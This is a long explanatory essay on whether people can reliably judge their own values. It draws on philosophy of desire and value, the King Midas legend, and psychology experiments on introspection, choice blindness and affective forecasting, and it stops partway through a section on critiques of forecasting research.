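# Whether people can reliably judge whether their own values and desires are good

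## What would it take to judge one's own values well?

People act on their desires and values, and mostly assume that both are sound. Philosophers and psychologists have studied, largely separately, whether people can tell when this assumption is wrong. Philosophers who work on ethics ask what makes a value good and how a sincere person could be mistaken about it. Psychologists test how accurately people understand their own minds, predict their feelings and rate their own character. The two fields need each other, because psychologists can't test people's judgement without some notion of a correct answer, and ethical theories don't show how often people judge correctly.

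### Desire, value and second-order desire

A desire is a state that inclines a person to bring something about, whether or not the person approves of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes a similar theory as the most widely held. On that theory, someone who wants tea is disposed to do whatever they believe will get them tea. Without the reference to belief, a stutter would count as a desire to stutter, because a person who stutters is disposed to do so. Rival theories tie desire to pleasure, or to the desired thing seeming good.

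A value is something a person cares about and also endorses as worth caring about. Zhang, in *Does valuing ice cream sandwiches make one a true gourmand and connoisseur*, describes a music lover who accepts that death metal is good music but decides that the headaches are not worth it. She approves of death metal but does not value it. Another of Zhang's characters wants to eat an ice cream sandwich to win a bet, and also happens to think ice cream sandwiches are good. Zhang doubts that she values them, because her opinion plays little part in her desire. Some philosophers take endorsement to be a judgement that the thing is good, while others take it to be a further desire directed at the original desire.

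That further desire is a second-order desire, which is a desire about one's own desires, such as wanting not to want a cigarette. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made the idea central to a 1971 paper on free will, and course notes from Pomona College describe his examples. Frankfurt's unwilling addict craves a drug and takes it, but wants not to want it. It makes sense for him to say that the force moving him is not his own. He desires the drug but does not value it. A second addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has the same craving but never considers whether he wants to have it.

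Not every second-order desire expresses a value. Lecture notes from MIT describe a person who wishes they wanted to give all their money to charity, because wanting to would show that they were an excellent person, but who would be horrified to actually give it away. Frankfurt therefore defines a narrower category, second-order volitions, in which a person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act.

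Frankfurt also describes a willing addict, who is delighted with his addiction and would not want to lose it. He endorses his craving, so by the definition above he values it, but his endorsement doesn't settle whether he is right to. The Pomona College notes also question whether a person's second-order desires are always what that person really wants. Someone brought up to be ashamed of resting, for example, might wrongly wish to be rid of the desire for rest. Endorsing a desire is itself an attitude that can be mistaken, and third- or fourth-order desires only add more attitudes of the same kind.

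The definition also implies that a person cannot hold a value while regarding it as worthless, because a desire they no longer endorse is only a desire. This makes it awkward to examine one's own values, since anyone who asks whether a value they hold is good has already answered yes, at least provisionally.

### Three abilities

Judging one's values well requires at least three abilities, which people tend to group together in everyday talk as "knowing yourself". The first is self-knowledge, in the narrow sense of knowing what one values. The second is foresight, the ability to predict what satisfying a value will bring. The third is evaluation, the ability to tell whether what one values is good.

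People can know how they feel now without being able to predict how they will feel later, because introspection has a limited scope. Introspection means forming beliefs about one's own mind by a method that others cannot use to learn about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) limits it to what is going on in the mind now or went on a moment ago. A voter can know by introspection how they feel about an election today, but to know that they will be depressed if their candidate loses, they also need other evidence, such as how they took the last defeat.

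Suppose a school offers a teacher the post of deputy head, with more authority and much less time in the classroom. She might have any one of the abilities needed to judge her own values well and lack the rest.

- She has self-knowledge only. What she cares about is being looked up to, and she says so frankly. She expects the post to content her for years, and she is bored by Christmas. It has never struck her that being looked up to might be a poor thing to arrange a career around.
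- She has foresight only. She predicts, correctly, that she will enjoy the job for a long time. She believes the enjoyment will come from helping the school, when it will come from having colleagues defer to her, and she sees nothing wrong with treating people as an audience.
- She has evaluation only. What she cares about most is teaching children, and she has sound reasons for thinking this worth caring about. But she has underrated how much it matters to her, believes that she would rather run things, and expects to be happy in an office.

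In the last version, her good judgement does not help her in practice, because she does not know how much the thing she has judged correctly matters to her. People need to know what they value before they can evaluate it. Knowing what they value without evaluating it is no safer, since it may only make them better at pursuing something bad.

### Two readings of King Midas

The legend of King Midas shows two different ways a granted wish can turn out badly. In Ovid's version, which Theoi's *Midas* gives in Brookes More's translation, the god Bacchus offers the king a reward of his choice for looking after Bacchus's old companion Silenus. Midas asks, "Cause whatsoever I shall touch to change at once to yellow gold." He tries the power on a twig, a stone, a clod of earth and an apple, and rejoices. But when his servants bring him a meal, the bread hardens in his hand and the wine turns to liquid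 gold in his mouth, and he begs Bacchus to take the gift back.

On one reading, Midas reasonably wished for more wealth but worded the wish badly, forgetting to exempt his food. In *AIs as Modern Genies*, Schneier and Raghavan apply the legend to software agents. They stress that the gods gave Midas exactly what he asked for, and that he could not have listed in advance every restriction the wish required. A reader commenting on the essay disagreed, saying Midas could have asked for the power to turn only rocks to gold. Both sides fault the wording of the wish rather than its aim. They treat the case as an execution failure, a bad outcome that arises because a worthwhile aim was badly stated or carried out.

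On the other reading, Midas wanted the wrong thing. Bacchus grieves as he grants the wish, before any bread has turned to gold, because Midas "had not sought better things", in a literal gloss of the Latin from Utah State University. Once cured, Midas abhors riches and goes to live in the woods rather than asking again with more careful wording. This is an aim failure, a bad outcome caused by seeking something not worth seeking.

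A rough test for whether the fault lies in a wish's aim or its wording is to keep the aim, fix the wording, and look at the result again. Suppose Midas's touch turned only rocks to gold, so that he could still eat and have as much gold as he wanted. If his life then went well, the problem was the wording. If he had used a god's favour to add to wealth he already had, and was no better off for it, the aim was also at fault.

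The test is harder to apply than it looks. Midas's change of heart is weak evidence about whether gold is worth wanting, because it was caused by hunger, which came from how he worded his wish. People can renounce a decent aim because they pursued it clumsily. In Ovid's telling, Midas also remains foolish afterward, and he is soon given ass's ears for being the only one present to object when Apollo's lyre is judged better than Pan's pipes.

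Whether a failure is one of aim or execution also depends on how the aim is described. Suppose Midas wanted gold for the sake of a comfortable life. Then his aim was comfort, gold was a badly chosen means, and the disaster looks like an execution failure again. Almost any aim failure can be excused this way by describing the aim more vaguely, and an aim as vague as "a good life" never counts as a mistake. The distinction is meaningful only if we describe the aim at the level of detail at which the person held it and would have defended it.

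### What "good" could mean

Whether Midas wanted the wrong thing also depends on what makes anything worth wanting.

Moral realism here means the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) starts from a thinner definition, that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of them are true, and treats independence as something only some accounts add. If moral truths are independent in this way, someone could sincerely endorse a value all their life and still be wrong. A realist can say, for example, that a person's disapproval of someone was genuine but misguided all along. Midas mostly harmed himself, so a realist who faults his wish needs a parallel claim about what is good for a person, but the argument has the same structure. On this view, judging values well is a separate ability,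 which someone with complete self-knowledge and perfect foresight could still lack.

Subjectivism is the view that what is good for or to a person depends on that person's own attitudes, actual or idealised. Simple subjectivism uses the actual ones. In the version described in the College of Charleston's *Rachels, Ch. 3, Subjectivism*, to call an act right is to say that one approves of it. The standard objection is that this makes sincere moral statements infallible, when people plainly do make moral mistakes. The objection slightly overstates the problem, since people can misread their own attitudes. But simple subjectivism does reduce judging one's values to knowing one's own attitudes. It implies that Midas was right to prize gold when he wanted it and right to loathe it later, so he can be criticised only for poor foresight or for confusion about what he felt.

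Idealising subjectivism allows more room for error. In *Dispositional theories of value*, Lewis (2009, first published 1989) proposes that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. If Midas had vividly imagined his food turning to gold before he made his wish, he presumably would not have wanted the golden touch, so the wish was a mistake by his own standards. On this view, evaluating one's values is something like predicting what one would care about after an improvement one has not undergone. Lewis notes that the definition raises the questions of which conditions are ideal and who "we" are, and any appeal to an idealised self raises the same questions.

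A simpler proposal is that the good is whatever satisfies a desire one desires to have. The philosopher G. E. Moore considered this proposal in 1903 and objected to all definitions of its kind that a person can grant that something fits the definition and still sensibly ask whether it is good. For example, a willing addict wants to desire the drug, but we can still ask whether taking it is good. Some realists reply that an open question proves little, because people could once sensibly ask whether water was H2O, and it was. This reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, means the proposal could still be true, but it gives no reason to believe it.

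### The missing answer key

A way of judging is reliable if it tends to give right answers across the cases in which people use it. One correct verdict does not establish reliability, since careless judges are sometimes lucky, and a person might be reliable about friendship but unreliable about money. (Psychologists often use "reliability" for the consistency of repeated measurements, but the sense here is closer to what they call validity.) To measure reliability, a researcher needs a set of cases, a person's verdicts on them, and the correct verdicts. Arithmetic tests come with an answer key, and a weather forecast can be checked against the next day's weather. The measurement problem is that there is no agreed answer key for whether values are good.

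In *The Prospects and Challenges of Measuring a Person's Overall Moral Goodness*, Sun and Schwitzgebel (2025) consider the closely related question of what it would take to build a "moralometer", an instrument that ranks people by how moral they are overall. There would have to be general facts about how moral people are. The instrument would have to pick out the right characteristics as good or bad, weigh them correctly against one another, and apply clearly and consistently across people and times.

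Researchers can measure how moral people are in two ways, and both have problems. They can fix the criteria themselves, for instance by scoring people on meat-eating, environmental behaviour and charitable donations. The score then reflects the researchers' ethics and counts against people who regard those behaviours as morally irrelevant. Or they can ask "How moral are you?" on a scale from 0 to 100. Each person then decides what "moral" means, so two people who both choose 70 may have rated different things. Circumstances complicate both methods, since giving away a $100 windfall is less clearly admirable in a parent whose children need dental work.

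Sun and Schwitzgebel think narrower traits such as honesty and compassion are less difficult to measure, though still hard. They also set aside any relativism so extreme that genocide would not be universally condemned. This leaves some standard for checking one's values, but it settles questions about atrocities and very few of the questions that ordinary people have about their own lives, such as how much ambition is too much or what they owe a neighbour.

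Without a key, researchers compare people's judgements with something else they can observe.

Consistency is the easiest comparison to make. If a person calls something worthwhile on Monday and worthless on Friday, and nothing relevant has changed, a realist or an idealising subjectivist can conclude that at least one verdict was wrong, though not which. A simple subjectivist need not accept even that, since each verdict may accurately report how the person felt that day. Consistency itself proves very little, since a miser who has never wavered is perfectly consistent.

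People can check their judgment of their own values against the views of those who know them well. Friends and colleagues notice conduct that the person overlooks or explains away. This matters most for character traits, which most philosophers think nobody can introspect directly. But friends and colleagues have their own loyalties and grudges, see only part of the person's life, and tend to come from the same circles. If everyone at a court admires wealth, for example, the courtiers will confirm the king's belief that his desire for it is good.

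The closest thing to an objective check on people's judgments of their own values is to compare how they expect to feel with how they later say they feel. But this tests whether they can predict their feelings and shows little about whether they can tell if their values are good. A cruel person may accurately predict how much they will enjoy being cruel. The experience can also change the person reporting on it. A willing addict, for example, will say that things turned out very well.

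Later consensus is the only one of these comparisons that can reveal a whole society's error. Many slaveholders sincerely endorsed slavery and had neighbours who agreed with them, and almost everyone now thinks they were wrong. But treating this as evidence about their judgement, rather than as a change of fashion, means holding that the later view is better, which already assumes some standard for moral progress. Later consensus also comes generations too late to help the people concerned, and some present opinions will presumably look wrong too.

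All four comparisons are better at revealing bad judgement than at confirming good judgement. On almost any theory of value, people have gone wrong somewhere if they contradict themselves, misread their own conduct in ways their friends can see, or keep mispredicting what will please them. But someone could pass all four tests and still want the wrong things. Evidence that people judge their own values badly is therefore much easier to find than evidence that they judge them well, and a long list of documented failures would partly reflect that imbalance.

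## Do people know what they value?

Researchers can test whether people know what they value by comparing what people say they care about with what they choose. This is easier than testing whether people can tell if their values are good. Psychologists have made such comparisons for about fifty years and still disagree about the results. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. Recent experiments suggest that people have more access than this, at least for some kinds of choice.

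### Observing one's reasons or inferring them

In Nisbett and Wilson's best-known study, 52 passers-by in a shop looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which pair was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when the researchers asked for reasons, and almost everyone denied that it had mattered when asked directly.

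Nisbett and Wilson's explanation is that people work out what would plausibly lead anyone to make the choice they made, using theories they share with the people around them, rather than looking inward to see why they chose. When someone says they enjoyed a party because they liked the people there, Nisbett and Wilson suspect that this person has asked why people in general enjoy parties, and has then checked only that their worst enemies weren't at this one. A stranger could have given the same answer, though it may well be right.

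Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this idea with a job application. Women read a file about an applicant for a counselling post. The researchers varied five details in the file, such as whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee at her interview. The women rated the applicant's likability, sympathy, intelligence and flexibility, and said how much each detail had influenced their ratings. Other women, who never saw the file, guessed how such details would influence their own judgment of an applicant.

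For the intelligence rating, the readers' accounts had a correlation of 0.94 with the real effects of the details. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.) But the outsiders' guesses did just as well, at 0.98. For the other three ratings, the readers' accounts had almost no correlation with the real effects, or a negative one, and the outsiders' guesses were no better. Readers and outsiders agreed closely with each other on all four ratings, as one would expect if both groups were relying on the same theories.

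A confabulation is a sincere but false or invented account of one's own reasons. The clearest examples come from patients who have had surgery to disconnect their brain hemispheres. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga showed a chicken claw to one hemisphere of a patient's brain and a snow scene to the other. The patient picked a picture of a chicken with his right hand and one of a snow shovel with his left. The hemisphere that controls speech had not seen the snow, but he explained at once that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

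People with intact brains might do something similar without anyone noticing, but the 1977 studies are weaker evidence for this than they appear. Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports. They also accepted that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, objected that Nisbett and Wilson had reviewed earlier research selectively and that participants' answers might reflect cues about what the experimenters expected.

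Another weakness of the job-application study is that it measures each detail's effect on the group, by comparing the average ratings of women who did and did not read about it. If the spilled coffee swayed most readers but had no effect on one woman, and she said so, the study would count her correct report as a mistake. To find out whether individuals can tell what influenced them, researchers need to measure what influenced each individual.

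*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stocking study examines the wrong thing. The stockings' position was a cause of the shoppers' decisions, and people can be ignorant of what caused a decision while being well aware of the decision-making itself. Nisbett and Wilson also conceded that people know their own emotions, evaluations and plans better than any observer does. A shopper who can't say why she prefers the pair on the right still knows that she prefers it, and an item's position on a table isn't something people value. So the study provides very little evidence that people are ignorant of their values.

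Hidden influences are more relevant to values when they reveal what a person cares about. Nisbett and Wilson cite experiments by Bibb Latané and John Darley, who found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when there are other witnesses. Latané and Darley asked participants in every way they could think of whether the other witnesses had influenced them, and the participants kept saying no. A person who gives that answer may be wrong about how far their concern for strangers goes.

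Two other psychologists, K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, modelled how people produce introspective reports and used the model to identify the conditions under which those reports are reliable (Von Eckhardt, 2017, *Introspection, psychology of*). Asking when introspection is reliable is more useful than asking whether it works in general, since the later experiments found very different levels of reliability for different kinds of attitude.

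### Reversed moral opinions

Someone who knows their own opinion should notice if it is swapped for the opposite one. Psychologists at Lund University in Sweden have tested this in several ways, and call the failure to notice "choice blindness". In their first experiment, participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenter then used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph, and asked why they had chosen it. Most people missed the swap. One participant who had chosen a dark-haired woman explained the choice by saying they loved blondes.

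In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) applied the method to moral opinions. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to fill in a survey attached to a clipboard.

1. Participants rated 12 statements from 1 ("completely disagree") to 9 ("completely agree"). About half the participants rated general moral principles, and the rest rated issues then in the Swedish news.
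2. Some of the statements on the first page were on a lightly glued slip of paper, which covered reversed versions of the same statements.
3. When participants folded the first page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck to a patch of stronger glue there and came away. The reversed statements now stood beside the participants' own ratings.
4. The experimenter asked participants to turn back to the first page, read three statements aloud and explain their ratings. Two of the three were reversed. To prevent misunderstandings, the experimenter also put the new position to them directly, in the form "so you do agree that...?"
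5. Afterwards the experimenter asked increasingly specific questions about whether anything had seemed odd, and then revealed the trick.

For example, a participant who had agreed that large-scale government monitoring of email and internet traffic should be forbidden would now appear to have agreed that it should be permitted.

Participants noticed about 47% of the reversals, counting the few that they only afterwards claimed to have found suspicious, and 69% of participants accepted at least one. They were more likely to notice a reversal if their original rating was far from neutral. But even when they had chosen 1 or 9, so that the reversal turned complete agreement into complete disagreement or vice versa, they missed about a third.

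Many participants then defended their new positions. Hall and colleagues gave transcripts of the explanations to three raters who did not know the original answers. The raters unanimously judged that 53% of participants had argued for the opposite of their original opinion at least once. Participants who described their moral opinions as strong were no more likely than others to correct a reversal.

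Hall and colleagues are reluctant to conclude that these people had no real opinions to begin with, because the issues were prominent in public debate, and the same standard would disqualify much of what opinion surveys measure. Trusting a sheet of paper with your own marks on it is also fairly reasonable, since people do misread forms. A participant who thought "I must have meant this" and looked for the best case for it was drawing a sensible conclusion from forged evidence. But they were still inferring their opinion from that evidence, and someone who knew their own opinion well should have trusted that knowledge over the paper.

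Participants may also have noticed more than they reported. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025), 41 people chose between pairs of colour photographs on a computer, which sometimes displayed the rejected photograph as if they had chosen it. Participants objected to 56% of these swaps at the time. After the researchers explained the trick, participants looked through all the pairs again and picked out 83% of the swaps they had not objected to. They rarely picked out a pair that had not been swapped.

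Ten of the 41 participants never objected, and nine of these said they had thought the wrong photographs were part of the experiment. Most of the ten said they had given reasons for whichever photograph was in front of them. Participants' pupils widened more at swapped photographs than at correct ones, even when they said nothing about the swap.

The results were less striking in a second experiment with black-and-white photographs of unfamiliar faces, where 23 participants later identified only 29% of the swaps they had not reported at the time. Grassi and colleagues estimate that, across both experiments, participants had noticed about two thirds of the swaps they did not report.

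This estimate may be too high. A person who sees a pair again after learning about the trick might remember which photograph they liked and work out that the computer had shown them the other, without having noticed at the time. The pupil measurements make it more likely that participants noticed swaps without saying so, but do not prove it. In the experiment with faces, pupils also widened at swaps that participants neither reported nor identified later. Either the participants noticed these swaps and forgot them, or pupils can react to a mismatch that the person is unaware of.

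Still, the finding changes how we should read the moral survey. Participants who noticed a reversal and played along knew their own opinions and were not confabulating, because confabulation has to be sincere. If the two-thirds estimate also held for the survey, the trick would have fooled participants in only about 18% of reversals, rather than 53%.

There are reasons to think the true figure is closer to 53%. Grassi's participants readily admitted afterwards that they had noticed swaps. Hall and colleagues also asked their participants whether they had noticed any. The participants had good reason to say yes, rather than admit they had argued against themselves, but only about 4% of the reversals came to light this way. But Hall and colleagues did not ask participants to pick out the reversed statements from a full list, which might have helped them remember more. Grassi and colleagues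 say their results may not fully apply to experiments that use physical tricks.

The Lund group has also tried making it easier for participants to object. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2023) had 80 people choose between faces with a mouse, and gave them a button labelled "I actually prefer the other face". Participants still accepted 77% of swapped faces. In some trials the researchers made the cursor veer to the wrong side of the screen, but then displayed the face the participant had wanted. Participants rejected that face 59% of the time. They seem to have judged what they wanted by where the cursor had gone, much as Nisbett and Wilson would predict. But they had seen each pair of unfamiliar faces for only three seconds, so they may have had little memory of which one they preferred.

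### Accurate reports about ordinary choices

Choice-blindness experiments show what can happen when someone plants false evidence about a person's opinions. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) studied how well people know their preferences when nobody interferes. Their paper, *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, reports five studies with 1,144 participants in the United States.

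Of these participants, 723 made choices of their own. Each chose 100 times between two homes to rent or between two films, described in a table of nine attributes. These included size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic for homes, and plot, dialogue and cinematography for films. The homes were imaginary, but people who chose between films had to watch the trailer for one of the films they picked. Participants then rated how much they had cared about each attribute, from "Didn't care about it at all" to "It completely determined my choices".

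To check the reports, Morris and colleagues worked out from the choices how much weight each person had given to each attribute. The standard model assumes that people give each option a total score, V, by multiplying its value on each attribute by the weight of that attribute and adding up the results:

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + ... + w₉x₉

For example, x₁ might be the size of a home, on a scale from 0 to 1, and w₁ would be how much size matters to the person choosing. The person picks the home with the higher score. A computer can then search for the weights that best predict all 100 choices. If someone keeps taking the larger home even when its kitchen is worse, the computer will assign a high weight to size and a low one to kitchens.

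Only 40% of participants seem to have decided in this way. The rest used shortcuts, such as deciding on a single attribute, treating every attribute they cared about as equally important, or noting which option was better on an attribute but not by how much. Morris and colleagues fitted models of these shortcuts too, whereas earlier researchers had assumed that everyone used the full method and so probably underestimated how well people understood their own choices.

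For each person, Morris and colleagues then calculated the correlation between the nine reported weights and the nine fitted ones. It averaged 0.80 in the first study of homes, 0.86 in a second study of homes that used a fresh set of choices for each participant, and 0.57 in the study of films. About half of the people choosing homes had relied on a single attribute, which makes a perfect correlation easy to get. Without them, the averages for homes were still 0.75 and 0.82.

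These results surprised specialists. Morris and colleagues described the studies of homes to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and none predicted more. Participants were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes. Between 35% and 47% correctly identified which shortcuts they had and had not used, compared with about one in six expected from guessing.

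A high correlation doesn't show that people were introspecting. They might have noticed that they kept picking the larger home, or assumed that they cared about whatever most renters care about. Morris and colleagues therefore recruited 600 observers, 421 of whom remained after exclusions. They showed each observer all the choices of one earlier participant and asked them to estimate that participant's weights. The observers had the same outward evidence as the original participant and the same general knowledge of homes and films. They also had more reason to try hard, because the researchers paid only the observers for accuracy.

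The observers' average correlation was about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, which was lower than the original participants' by 0.17 and 0.25. The observers should have done equally well if the participants had only been inferring their weights, so the participants evidently knew something that their choices did not reveal.

Nisbett and Wilson proposed in 1977 that people are aware of an influence only if they can report it more accurately than observers who have a general description of the situation. Morris's participants met this standard for awareness, because they were more accurate than observers who had much more than a general description.

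The original participants do not seem to have relied on other private information, such as memories of homes they had lived in. People with more experience of renting or of films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they were demographically similar to the person they were judging. Nisbett and Wilson, who always accepted that people can know what they paid attention to, could also reply that participants remembered this and had no insight into how they had decided. Either way, people know what they value better than a well-informed stranger does, although the observers' score of 0.63 shows that a stranger can learn a good deal about someone's taste in homes.

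Individual accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. How people had made their choices and how well they understood the questions explained some of this variation, but tests of attention and reasoning did not predict who would be accurate. People who rated themselves as more insightful about their own minds were no more accurate than others, so people's sense of knowing themselves well is poor evidence that they do. Similarly, in the moral survey, people who believed they had strong moral opinions were no better at noticing that someone had reversed them.

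### Morally important attitudes

The philosopher Schwitzgebel argues in *Self-Ignorance* that people know their trivial attitudes well and their morally important ones badly. Knowing a trivial attitude, such as how much one cares about kitchens, is not usually what people mean by self-knowledge.

Schwitzgebel starts with how people answer questions about their attitudes. Someone who is asked whether they think it will rain tomorrow considers the weather, not their own mind, and reports the answer as their belief. This works because the belief affects little beyond plans such as whether to carry an umbrella. Attitudes such as respect for other people affect far more, including how a person treats a cashier, whom they find impressive and what they feel when a rival succeeds. He thinks that having such an attitude means having this whole pattern of behaviour and reactions, and that what a person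 sincerely says is only part of it. People cannot introspect the pattern, so they assume that it matches what they say, or generalise from memories that flatter them.

Schwitzgebel gives the example of Ralph, an imaginary philosophy professor who argues sincerely and well that men and women are equally intelligent. But the women in Ralph's classes rarely look bright to him, and he is more surprised when a woman makes a good point than when a man does. Ralph is in no better position to know this about himself than colleagues who have watched him, and he has a motive not to see it. Schwitzgebel also uses himself as an example. He says he values family over work, but he leaves for work early, comes home late, and takes more pleasure in his growing prestige than in his son's successes at school.

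The most disputable step is the claim that an attitude consists in the whole pattern. One could reply that Ralph does believe in equality and fails to live up to it. Schwitzgebel's own view is that Ralph is somewhere in between believing and not believing. But his argument can work without this step. If a value is something a person both cares about and endorses, then Schwitzgebel does value his family, and he knows that he does. He may not know, though, how much he cares about his family compared with his work, and what time he comes home depends on how the two compare. The teacher who underrates how much teaching matters to her, and so takes a job running the school, makes the same kind of mistake.

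There is little direct evidence on whether such mistakes are common. Ralph is invented, and one philosopher's confession does not show what most people are like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers have no agreed way of measuring attitudes that would override people's own reports. Psychologists have tried to detect hidden racial attitudes from how quickly people pair faces with pleasant or unpleasant words, but the best-known test of this kind gives inconsistent results when the same person takes it twice and is only weakly related to other measures of racism.

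The moral survey gives Schwitzgebel partial support. Even allowing generously for people who noticed but said nothing, some lost track of their moral opinions within minutes. But the survey compares what people say with what they said earlier, whereas Schwitzgebel is concerned with the gap between what people say and how they live. Ralph at least argues for the same side each time, so if anything the survey suggests a problem that Schwitzgebel does not raise, which is that what people say can itself be inconsistent.

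Some results also count against the idea that people know an attitude less well the more it matters. Participants in the moral survey noticed more reversals of their strongest opinions. Politically active participants were better at spotting reversals immediately if they had rated current issues rather than abstract principles. Grassi and colleagues mention another experiment in which participants detected almost all of the changes researchers made to their answers about their own misconduct, such as cheating in an exam. So moral importance alone does not make something hard to know about oneself. People can remember a concrete fact, such as whether they cheated, more easily than they can sum up how they treat others.

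The studies of homes and films support the optimistic half of Schwitzgebel's view more strongly than most specialists expected. They don't test the pessimistic half, because few people's self-respect depends on which features they value in a home or film. Morris and colleagues suspect that people would be less accurate about choices involving other people, where they may prefer not to know their own biases. Researchers could adapt the method, for example by giving parents a hundred choices between opportunities at work and time with their children. But this would measure only what parents choose on a screen, and Schwitzgebel is concerned with when they actually leave the office.

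### Reconciling the results

The two main experiments seem to conflict, since people described their priorities accurately in one and defended opinions they had just rejected in the other. This is partly because the tasks were so different. Choosing between homes a hundred times makes people trade attributes off against one another and gives them many chances to see what they are willing to give up, whereas rating a moral statement takes a few seconds and requires no trade-off.

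It is also easy to argue both for and against a general statement. One of the survey's principles was that an action can be permissible even if it might harm the innocent. Most people can think of cases that fit this principle and cases that fit its opposite, so a person might defend both without changing their mind about any case. But generality can't be the whole explanation, because participants corrected only slightly more of the reversals when the statements were about specific issues in the news (50%, compared with 44% for general principles).

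The false evidence probably matters more. Hall and colleagues showed their participants a forged record, which Morris and colleagues did not do. A witness may remember an event accurately and still change their account when shown a convincing fake diary. Likewise, people could know what they value well enough for everyday use and still change their minds about it under pressure. If so, people who report their values accurately in a quiet experiment might still be misled by a skilled salesman, or by a family that keeps telling them what they really want.

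The experiments also measure different parts of valuing something. The weights in the home and film studies show how strongly each attribute influenced a person's choices, which is a matter of desire. A person could give great weight to having an impressive address and be ashamed of doing so. The moral survey measured what people endorse, not whether they act on it. Together, the results suggest that people often know what moves them in small, repeated choices, but know what they endorse less well than they think. Neither experiment tests what people know about the desires that move them in the most important parts of their lives, where Schwitzgebel expects them to do worst.

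Even perfect accuracy about one's weights would not show that the weights are good. The correlation that Morris and colleagues calculate only compares what a person reports with what that person chose. Two landlords might choose between tenants, one mainly by references and the other mainly by skin colour. If each said so, both would get nearly perfect scores. If the first landlord then began choosing mainly by skin colour and said so, his score would stay the same.

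Morris and colleagues did ask participants how one should choose, but they asked about the short cuts, not the weights, and did not analyse the answers. A friend or an AI system that works out a person's priorities from their choices faces the same limit, because choices show what a person goes for, not whether it is worth having. For example, a renter may correctly report choosing a flat on size alone, yet the choice may be a bad one because the flat is beside a motorway.

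## Do people know whether getting what they want will be good for them?

A renter who chooses a flat beside a motorway because it is large may know exactly what she wants and still have little idea how she will feel after a year of traffic noise. Psychologists call predicting one's own future feelings affective forecasting. In *Miswanting* (2000), Gilbert and Wilson, who began much of the research on it, gave the name miswanting to one forecasting error, which is wanting something in the mistaken belief that having it will make you happy.

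People pursue many things mainly because they expect to enjoy them, and researchers can compare that expectation with how much people later report enjoying them. Wilson and Gilbert (2003) go further and suggest that many questions about the future, such as whether one will marry, are really about how happy one will be. This overstates the case, since a parent who wonders whether a sick child will recover isn't wondering about their own mood.

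### Forecasts of success and failure

In *Immune Neglect*, Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998) surveyed academics at the University of Texas at Austin about tenure, the permanent post that a university grants or refuses after a trial of several years. Thirty-three assistant professors awaiting a decision predicted, on a scale from 1 to 7, how happy they would be at various times after getting tenure and after failing to get it. Another 67 people, 47 who had got tenure and 20 who had not, rated their current happiness.

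| Time since the decision | Outcome | Predicted happiness | Reported happiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 years | Tenure | 5.90 | 5.24 |
| Up to 5 years | No tenure | 3.42 | 4.71 |
| 6 to 10 years | Tenure | 5.65 | 5.82 |
| 6 to 10 years | No tenure | 4.97 | 5.23 |

The forecasters expected tenure to make a difference of about two and a half points in the first five years. The reported difference was about half a point, which could easily be due to chance in so small a group. Their forecasts for the later years were accurate.

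Only seven people in the tenure study had failed to get tenure in the previous five years, and the forecasts and the results came from different people. Gilbert and colleagues point out that academics who would mind failure most may work hardest to avoid it, so those who fail may care least. They therefore followed a single group of voters through the 1994 election for governor of Texas. Supporters of the losing candidate had expected their happiness to be 4.07 a month after a defeat, but it was 5.33, slightly higher than before the vote. The researchers reached only 25 of the original 57 voters for this follow-up.

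People predicted reactions to good outcomes more accurately. Students without a partner were almost exactly right about how happy students in relationships were. Across the studies of tenure, the election and romantic break-ups, people greatly overestimated how bad they would feel after bad events, but hardly overestimated how good they would feel after good ones. These studies mostly show people dreading things that turn out to be bearable, rather than chasing things that then disappoint them, as the word "miswanting" suggests. Someone who stays in a dull career for fear of failing in another may be overestimating how bad failure would feel.

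Gilbert and colleagues list six possible causes of the error, and later research has concentrated on two of them. One is focalism, thinking about a single event and forgetting everything else that will be going on. When an academic imagines losing her job, she pictures the day the letter arrives and leaves out the new job, the friends and the meals of the following three years. Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025) describes a related mistake. People trying to imagine being blind tend to imagine going blind, which is much worse than an ordinary day several years later.

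The other cause is that people fail to allow for their own ability to recover. After a setback, they find excuses and consolations, defences that Gilbert and colleagues compare to an immune system. To test whether people foresee these defences, the researchers told students that they had the worst of three personality types. Some students heard that a computer program had classified them, which made the result easy to dismiss, and others heard that a team of skilled clinicians had. Students who only predicted their reactions expected to feel equally bad in both cases. The losing voters in Texas also failed to foresee that they would come to think better of the winner, George W. Bush. Their opinion of him improved within a month, before he had taken office, so nothing he did in office can explain the change.

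### The dispute over the questions

Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) argued in *Accuracy and Artifact* that the standard method exaggerates people's errors in predicting their feelings. Researchers ask people to imagine an event, such as an election defeat, and predict how happy they will be "in general" some time afterwards. Later they ask how happy those people are in general, without mentioning the event. But people who have just imagined the defeat may take the first question to be about it. If so, they predict how they will feel when thinking about the defeat, then report how they feel when thinking about other things.

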